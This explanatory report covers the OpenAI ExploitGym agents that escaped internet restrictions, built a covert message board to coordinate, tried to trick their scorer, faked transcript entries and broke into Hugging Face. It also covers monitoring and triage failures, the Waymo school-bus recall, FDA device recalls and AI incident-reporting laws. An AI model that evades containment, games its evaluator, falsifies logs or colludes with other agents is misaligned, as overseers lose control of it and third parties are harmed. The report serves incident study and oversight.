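OpenAI took about two months to learn what its agent had done at the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and Google's confirmation came about four months after its test. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the earliest of Anthropic's faulty tests took place in April, so more than three months may have passed before the company told the public. Only the Hugging Face case can be timed stage by stage.

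### The warnings before July 11

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while they were taking a test called ExploitGym. The test measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in isolated environments and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the behaviour began in training about two months earlier. On May 8, an agent that could not finish its task without the internet tried to break into an internal service that supplied software packages. On May 12, another agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the notes and replied, turning the service into an improvised message board. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet. Around then, an internal team saw signs of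 both the messages and the forbidden internet access, but the agents kept using the board for almost six more weeks.

On June 27 a security monitor raised an alarm. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI discovered only then that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company closed the flaw they had used, put a rebuilt service online on July 6 and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

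Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. By that afternoon they had set up a new message board, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face.

The time to detect depends on which event counts as the first error. OpenAI's decisive alarm came on July 19, 8 days after the break-in at Hugging Face and 54 days after agents first reached the internet. The main weakness was triage rather than detection. An earlier alarm came on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, but OpenAI's staff treated the activity as a side effect of a test that was supposed to involve hacking.

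The July 6 repair was also incomplete. OpenAI had removed a defect in the software, and the new version no longer contained the old messages. But the agents that set up the new board ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the internet access were available. The engineers had not changed the model's weights, so it kept whatever it had learned from this.

### How two companies traced the same attack

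Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate real warnings from the daily noise. Hugging Face cut off the attackers on July 13 and told the public on July 16. By then it had used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

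This analysis showed what the attackers had done, but not who they were. Hugging Face wrote on July 16 that it did not know which model had powered them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's alarm on July 19 concerned its internal systems, and nothing connected it with Hugging Face at first. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alarm. On July 20 they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. Its investigators had also found in their records the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026) highlights this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

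OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the break-in to OpenAI's agents nine days after it happened, through a routine request to cancel passwords. Until then, Hugging Face had traces of an intruder but no access to OpenAI's complete records of its agents' actions, and OpenAI had no reason to search those records for Hugging Face.

### What the outside investigators could read

OpenAI invited two research organisations that study the risks of AI, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. They read two sets of records:

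- more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board
- about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs, including their written reasoning

They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and concluded that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and 13. About 1,200 agents were active on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Cotra recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that when she had earlier read news reports of agents leaving each other notes, she assumed they were a garbled account of something more ordinary.

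The limits on the investigation matter for any judgement about causes. The investigators could not run the experimental model that powered about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI told them it had cut off its own researchers' access to the model too. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, although the company gave them more data when they asked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They also admit that their wish to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators affected some decisions about the text, though they stand by their findings.

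OpenAI's agreement with the investigators did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked or whether the planned repairs were adequate. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week, but it is not a check on OpenAI's diagnosis or corrections. Some commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a discussion page about the report, were surprised by the narrow terms. One of them pointed out in OpenAI's defence that the company had invited the investigators back twice when the first data proved insufficient.

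The records were not fully reliable. At least 96 transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out more careful fakes, which would have been harder to find.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. At first, the accepted explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. Fortune (2026) gave this explanation in July, and OpenAI's technical report also describes agents looking for solutions online.

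Their argument rests partly on the fact that, within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct final answers without doing the tasks. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. If it did, stolen answers would have been of little use to them, but information about the scorer would have been valuable. In fact, OpenAI had not set up such a check.

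The figures behind this conclusion are weaker than the argument. The investigators had AI agents label the motives of 100 attacking agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each could receive several labels. Of these, 97 were labelled as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' records. When the labelling agent had to choose one main motive for each, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully. They also note that the two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer.

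The account therefore depends on the agents' written reasoning reflecting why they acted, which is not certain for any model, and on the labelling model, GPT-5.6 Sol, having read that reasoning correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the attackers. It made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators saw no case of it misleading them on purpose, but they could not rule this out.

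Researchers could test the explanation more directly by running the same model on the same tasks but telling it that the scorer looks only at the final answer. If the explanation is right, attacks meant to fool the scorer should largely disappear, while attacks meant to find solutions to the tasks should continue. The test would require access to the model, which OpenAI has locked away.

### What OpenAI found in training

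OpenAI's own investigation found several causes that probably worked together. The clearest evidence concerns impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had reasoned for longer. The same kind of segmentation traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to its Nerdy personality.

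OpenAI also used AI to review the reasoning in millions of past runs and found cases where training had rewarded agents for getting round the limits of their environment, for example by copying a reference answer they should not have been able to open. In one training run that contributed to the main model, this kind of probing became more frequent as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents did not become more frequent overall, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply.

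These trends fit the idea that training taught the behaviour, but they are correlations. Retraining without the rewarded examples would be a stronger test, as it was for OLMo 2. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym less than a hundredth as often with the company's production harness and system prompt as with the simpler prompts it uses for research. This suggests that a good harness can suppress the behaviour, but the tendency would remain in the weights, as it did with the goblins in Codex.

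### Pauses, monitors and a shelved release

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on July 20 and cut most of the research environment's connections to the internet. By July 23 it believed it had shut down all work with the experimental model and related models, but on July 29 it found one more version and shut that down too.

OpenAI's longer-term measures include stricter isolation, rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour during training, and automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It wants its monitors to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On June 27, by contrast, the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI says that the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the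 break-in at Hugging Face. But it knew what to look for when it made this estimate, which does not show how often the monitors raise false alarms or whether they would detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI also paused training as a corrective measure. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic announced on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

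Pausing training prevents new errors while the pause lasts and gives engineers time to find the cause, but the model is the same when training resumes unless they have changed something. OpenAI had another incident on September 20, 23 days after it restarted its largest run. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past the restrictions on internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By September 25 it had announced a much broader pause, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites in the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when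 it was confident in its additional safeguards.

Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In the company's tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

### Did the repairs fail, or did monitoring improve?

*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a blog post written in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, groups the Hugging Face attack with GPT-4o's flattery. It blames OpenAI's habit of training models hard until their visible behaviour looks right, with little attention to their underlying motives. The post contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which the author thought had avoided such failures. The author later withdrew that claim and told readers to discount the rest of the argument accordingly. If companies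 with different approaches to training have similar break-ins, the cause is less likely to be peculiar to OpenAI.

The narrower claim, that security repairs alone are not enough, has better support. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security controls. In July, agents found another route within two days of OpenAI closing one, which supports that expectation. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, which means that the model's aims were at fault as well as the barriers around it.

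The other reading is that companies now find incidents they would previously have missed. The dates partly support this. Google's test, the Medicare incident and at least the earliest of Anthropic's cases happened between April and June, before anyone had heard of the Hugging Face attack, but became public between late July and September. The run of disclosures that summer is therefore weak evidence that break-ins were becoming more common. OpenAI also responded faster in September, disclosing the September 20 incident within five days. In the spring, agents had used the internet for weeks before the company intervened.

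However, OpenAI searched the records of its earlier training run retrospectively, so improvements in monitoring during the run cannot explain the rise in serious misbehaviour. But that run took place before the repairs, so the trend does not show whether they worked.

To measure that, OpenAI would have to count incidents per million agent runs before and after the repairs, using the same monitor on both sets of records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. Like most public collections of incidents, that total doesn't account for how much the agents were used, so it cannot show a trend.

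The two readings are compatible, and the evidence partly supports both. OpenAI became quicker at noticing and stopping such incidents, and the one in September was far smaller than the one in July. But an agent still got past the restrictions two months after the company began strengthening them, and a newer model failed to stay within its limits in internal tests. OpenAI caught that failure before release, which is an improvement in detection, but the failure suggests that the company had not yet removed the cause.

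METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Its own investigators had neither kind of access in July and August, and would need both to check whether a fix had changed how a model tends to behave.

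## How do recalls and reporting laws make companies repair AI systems?

OpenAI decided which outside investigators could examine the Hugging Face attack and what they could look into. Makers of cars and medical devices in the United States have less control over investigations, because federal agencies can demand their records and reopen a case if a repair seems to have failed. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has been going through this process since October 2025.

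### Why the cars drove on

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side, is out. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its far side while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on October 17. Although NHTSA knew of only one incident, its investigators reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that there had probably been others, because Waymo's cars covered about two million miles a week.

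The Georgia case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from the cameras on all 519 of its buses. An assistant chief of the district's police said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had reported nothing. By November 20, the district had found 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles since the school year began in August, about 1.5 a week.

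Waymo's engineers had noticed a problem too, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo had to submit to NHTSA. The first case they know of also happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. They found the cause in October while examining why such events had become more frequent.

Waymo's driving software has features that keep its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After this change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the path. Waymo says the older features had never caused this before the release. Like the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning,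 this defect came from how separate parts of the software worked together.

On October 30, Waymo decided to send out a correction without waiting for its next regular release. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, finishing 56 days after the first known event. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

On November 24, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had a fix and would file a recall for it. Waymo's safety board decided on December 2 to issue a recall. The company filed it on December 10, 23 days after the last car had received the new software, which didn't require a trip to a garage. The recall therefore did not cause this repair, and Waymo's chronology does not show whether the federal investigation sped it up. But the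 filing made Waymo's diagnosis and the date of the completed repair public, so others could count any later incidents.

### Violations after the repair

The district's lawyers told Waymo in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that five of the 19 passes happened after November 5, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of these cars may have been running the old software, because the update did not reach the whole fleet until November 17.

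That can't explain the later cases. By December 1 Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In early December Austin's school district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. After that, the cars "had another two or three violations," the district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the latest violations to December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12.

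That makes four or five passes in the eight weeks after the update. About three of those weeks were school holidays, so the rate was roughly one per school week, compared with 1.5 before. Waymo told FOX 7 that it had seen "material improvement". The figures are compatible with that, but with so few cases, the difference could also be due to chance.

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. This would have prevented the errors during those hours, whatever their cause. According to the district, Waymo refused.

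The recall report leaves out one cause of the January 12 violation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. These findings are preliminary, but they suggest that the November repair could have worked as designed and still not have prevented this violation.

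### Counting passes or counting a defect

Waymo and the school districts were counting different things.

| Who counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, in its recall report | September 25 to November 14, 2025 | 12 citations related to the defect |
| Austin school district | August to November 20, 2025 | 19 illegal passes |
| Austin school district | August 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 24 illegal passes |
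| Atlanta schools | May 2025 to late January 2026 | 9 illegal passes |
| NHTSA | Up to November 2026 | Total not public; most incidents after November 17, 2025 |

Waymo's number includes only the citations that the company linked to the defect it had found. It therefore omits at least seven of the 19 passes in Austin, either because Waymo attributed them to something else or because it did not know about them. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine passes in Atlanta, over a period that starts three months before the release that Waymo blames. Any that happened before that release must have had another cause.

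An outside count of passes is useful even if no one has found the right cause, though it can't identify causes itself. Within weeks, such a count showed that children in Austin were still at risk, although Waymo had correctly reported that all its cars had the new software.

The outside counts have their own weakness because they don't measure how often the cars encounter school buses. The district's police pointed out that about 98% of drivers who got a ticket in the first semester did not get a second one. This comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage because it treats a whole fleet as one driver, and the fleet meets far more buses than any one person does. But the cars share their software, so one good repair should correct all of them, while a ticket teaches only the driver who receives it. Waymo said its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week nationwide,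 but it did not give the number for Austin.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo had finished the software update, and that the agency wants to find out why. NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential in its public filing, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

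"Most" is hard to interpret without the total, because the period after the update was much longer than the period before. Suppose NHTSA knew of 20 passes in the eight weeks up to November 17, 2025, and 30 in the 50 weeks after that. Then 60% of the passes would have come after the update, but the rate would have fallen from 2.5 a week to 0.6. The update would have prevented most of the errors without removing every cause.

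Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If so, later changes may have achieved what the November update did not. But schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires camera video and a police officer to review it. The event that Waymo lists as the first led to no citation. As of November 2026, NHTSA had not concluded that the repair failed. The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so its findings are due in early 2027 at the earliest.

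Waymo handled another defect more cautiously in 2026. In June it filed a recall report with NHTSA (2026) about its cars' behaviour around construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it could identify the root causes, began updating the software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25. In May it had recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), every affected car had by then received an interim remedy.

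### Recalls of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised far more kinds of AI product than NHTSA oversees, so researchers can look for patterns in recalls of these products. Most AI-enabled devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require a trial on patients.

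In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 authorised devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events for 60 of them (6.3%). Each pairing of a device with a recall number counts as one event, so a single defect can appear several times. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 events, delayed or lost functions for 44, physical hazards for 14 and biochemical hazards for 13.

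Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of authorisation, about double the rate earlier research found for all 510(k) devices. Part of the difference is probably because many AI devices are new. A device authorised in 2024, for example, could only have had an early recall by the time of the study.

These categories describe what went wrong but not why. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the root causes recorded for 162 recalls of AI devices.

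| Recorded cause | AI devices | Devices with software problems | All other 510(k) devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 42% | 32% | 7% |
| Under investigation by the firm | 23% | 6% | 9% |
| Device design | 8% | 15% | 14% |

In nearly a quarter of the AI recalls, the database still listed no cause. This might be because defects in AI devices are harder to diagnose, or because their recalls are more recent and more of the investigations are unfinished. The study doesn't separate the two explanations. The manufacturer normally analyzes the cause itself, and the FDA checks whether its reasoning makes sense.

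Even a completed entry can be uninformative. The FDA's list of causes has separate categories for packaging, storage and mixed-up labels, but none for training data or a model's weights. A hospital that sees "software design" listed as the cause can't tell whether the manufacturer corrected a line of code or retrained the model.

The database also does not show how quickly firms repair their devices. When the study by Lee and colleagues ended, 108 of the 182 events (59.3%) were unresolved, 20 of them for more than three years. A recall stays open until the FDA accepts that the firm has made all reasonable efforts, so some of these devices may have been working properly for a long time. The study also leaves out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so it misses some repairs.

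Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with a machine but only 2.1% of software-only products. Many recalls of "AI-enabled" devices may therefore have nothing to do with the AI.

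Both studies link recalls to a lack of clinical testing. In Ren's data, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The evidence was weaker after Ren's team accounted for other device features. Missing information about clinical studies was associated with a 39% higher risk of recall at any given time, but plausible values ranged from 16% lower to more than three times as high.

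### Approving a repair in advance

A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again if it changes an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This rule suits hip implants, whose designs seldom change, but it can delay repairs to software that learns from data, because the usual repair is further training, which changes the model's behaviour on all inputs. Suppose a program that looks for strokes in brain scans misses some on images from a new brand of scanner. The manufacturer might have a better version within weeks, but hospitals would keep using the faulty one while the FDA reviewed the replacement. Manufacturers would also have a reason to postpone small repairs until they had enough of them to justify an application.

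Congress addressed this problem in December 2022 by allowing the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer expects to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

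In the stroke example, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain the program on images from new scanners. The manufacturer could send the new version to hospitals without another application only if it finds at least 90% of the strokes in a held-out set and does no worse than before on the old scanners.

In effect, the FDA reviews the method of verification once, and the manufacturer then applies it many times. This depends on the manufacturer foreseeing what will need to change. It would have done little for a defect like Waymo's, since nobody expected new predictions about traffic to make a car drive past a school bus. Neither Lee's team nor Ren's compared devices with and without such a plan, so their studies can't show whether the plans speed up repairs.

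### Laws on AI itself

Chatbots, coding agents and the models behind them have no regulator with powers like those of NHTSA or the FDA. Legislators in Europe and several US states have instead written new laws, which differ in whether they require a company to report a failure, explain it or repair it.

The EU's AI Act, the most demanding of these laws, applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 72, the provider of such a system must collect data on how it performs in use. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes.

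Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if critical infrastructure is disrupted. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate and take corrective action, but it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The kitchen shop would have destroyed such evidence if it had deleted the old refund page without keeping a copy.

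These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), the new dates are December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm, and asks for an analysis of the root cause.

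California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with very large amounts of computation, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to state the cause or fix it. But large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to such incidents, and the state can fine them if they don't follow it.

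New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). It too is mainly a reporting law, and it gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred.

| Law | Deadline for a report | Diagnosis required? | Repair required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | 2, 10 or 15 days | Yes | Yes |
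| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Only in the voluntary code | Developers must report possible corrective measures |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No | No, beyond the developer's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | No | No |

The state laws also define incidents narrowly. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, harm from catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developers to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. ChatGPT's flattery and Claude Code's decline would probably not have qualified. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify, because the definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking ability.

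Deadlines this short can also pass before a company finds the cause. Anthropic needed more than a week to discover and confirm the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, and OpenAI took over a month to publish its technical report on the break-in. A company that reports after 72 hours can often say only what happened. The EU rules for high-risk systems therefore require an investigation after the first report. California lets a developer amend its report when it learns more but does not require it to, so the state may never learn the cause.

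## When does correcting errors quickly matter more than making fewer?

Deadlines for reports and repairs make sense only if errors will happen anyway. A company can also assume that errors will happen and spend its money on logs, alarms and repairs, or it can spend that money on a model that makes fewer errors. Engineers who ran websites in the early 2000s faced a similar choice, and some argued for fast recovery.

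### The argument from web servers

Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford called their approach Recovery-Oriented Computing. *Embracing Failure* (Brown and Patterson, 2001) blamed frequent outages on engineers who put too much effort into avoiding failures and too little into repairing them. Internet companies changed their software every week, bought cheap hardware and relied on staff who made mistakes under stress. Rare faults also happened often in large systems. Google's search cluster had about 8,000 machines, so a memory fault that hit 1% of them each year stopped more than one a week.

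The approach rests on a standard formula:

Availability = MTTF ÷ (MTTF + MTTR)

Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004), in *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*, point out that cutting a system's mean time to recover (MTTR) tenfold reduces downtime as much as making its mean time to failure (MTTF) ten times as long. Suppose a service works for an average of 1,000 hours before failing and takes 10 hours to recover, so it is down 0.99% of the time. Recovering in 1 hour lowers this to 0.1%, and so does working for 10,000 hours between failures.

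A system that fails more often can be available more of the time if it recovers faster. A service that runs for 100 days between failures and takes 10 days to recover is down for 10 of every 110 days, or 9.1% of the time. A service that runs for 20 days between failures but recovers in one day is down for 1 of every 21 days, or 4.8% of the time.

The availability formula gives equal weight to less frequent failures and faster recovery. The researchers preferred faster recovery partly because customers could check it. In *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), Armando Fox notes that disk makers claimed 120 years between failures, which takes many machines and years to verify, while recoveries lasted hours or days. He also argues that short outages do less damage. In April 2002, eBay had a 280-minute outage that made the news. One six-minute outage a week would have given about the same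 availability over a year, but each would have affected far fewer people.

John Allspaw, who worked on operations at the online marketplace Etsy, gave the idea its best-known wording in 2010 in *MTTR is more important than MTBF (for most types of F)*. He uses MTBF, the mean time between failures, in place of MTTF. He compares a Jeep, which its owner can repair quickly with simple tools, to a Rolls-Royce, which rarely breaks down but then needs a long and expensive repair by its maker. He wants websites to be like Jeeps. He limits the claim to "most types" of failure because some, such as accidental data loss, should never happen.

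In 2017 he added a note rejecting his own use of averages. He wrote that incidents differ too much to average and that people can argue endlessly about when one began.

The replies to Allspaw's post on his blog, Kitchen Soap, make the choice look more like a question of budget. One reader observed that recovering quickly costs more in daily operations, while making failures rare costs more in initial investment. Another, who signed as Eric and had worked at the search company Inktomi, supported focusing on recovery time, but wrote that his team turned to it once failures were already fairly rare, because further progress was easier there.

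### Recovery without diagnosis

In this literature, recovery usually means getting the service running again, which may leave the cause in place. Candea and colleagues cite estimates that 60% of unplanned downtime in businesses came from application failures and hardware faults, and that 80% of those were transient, so a restart would clear them. Their system restarts the smallest suspect component first, then progressively larger parts that contain it, until the symptoms stop or a person has to step in.

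Many AI errors persist after a restart or a model rollback. For instance, restarting the kitchen shop's chatbot or rolling back its model would leave the stale refund page in place.

The availability formula also misses errors when a chatbot answers promptly but wrongly, because the service is still up. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that uptime means little even for ordinary services spread around the world, since some part of them is nearly always working. Counting successful requests works better. For AI errors, the count also has to reflect how much harm each wrong answer does.

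### Counting harm

A simple formula multiplies five quantities:

Harm per year = N × U × D × C × S

| Factor | Meaning | Invented value for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| N | New causes of error per year | 12 |
| U | Uses that each cause spoils per day | 20 |
| D | Days until someone stops the errors | 30 |
| C | Cost of one error | €15 |
| S | Share of errors that nobody can undo | 0.5 |

With these values, the shop's errors cost it and its customers 12 × 20 × 30 × €15 × 0.5 = €54,000 a year. The factor S counts a fully reversed error, such as a wrong refund decision that the shop later corrects, as costing nothing.

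Halving the number of new causes would save the shop €27,000 a year, and so would halving the days until correction, so the shop should start with whichever costs less. If better testing would halve the causes for €20,000 a year, and better logs and alarms would halve the delay for €8,000, it should buy the logs and alarms first. The yearly harm would then be €27,000, and the testing would save only €13,500, less than it costs. A shop that already corrected errors within a day would save even less by working faster.

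*The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google makes the same kind of trade. It names three ways to make a service more reliable, which correspond to N, U and D: fewer outages, outages that affect fewer users, and faster recovery. Its example is a service that may be down for 0.01% of the year, or 53 minutes. Other services it depends on use up 26 of those minutes, leaving 27. The team expects one complete outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of users, which is equivalent to 1.6 complete outages. It therefore has 17 minutes for each, with 2 to detect the problem, 5 for an engineer to start work and 10 to stop the damage. If 17 minutes is unrealistic, the team can instead limit how many users each outage affects. If all four outages affected only a fifth of users, it would have about 34 minutes for each.

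The harm formula can give a badly wrong total when applied to averages. Suppose one cause spoils 100 replies a day and the company stops it in 2 days, while another spoils 2 a day and runs for 58 days. The true total is 200 + 116 = 316 bad replies. The average cause spoils 51 a day and lasts 30 days, which would give 3,060 for the two. Engineers rightly attend to the worst problems first, so the causes that spoil the most replies each day tend to be stopped soonest. A company should therefore calculate the harm from each cause separately and add the results.

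### Learning from errors

A correction limits the damage from one cause of errors. If it removes the cause, it also lowers the error rate from then on, so a system that starts out worse may eventually make fewer errors than one that started out better.

Engineers who build vehicles, weapons and machinery call this effect *reliability growth* and have studied it for decades. Hall (2008) defines it as eliminating design weaknesses in prototypes by finding, analysing and effectively correcting their failure modes. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference* defines a *failure mode* as a problem together with its root cause, so a leaking seal with two different root causes counts as two failure modes and needs two repairs.

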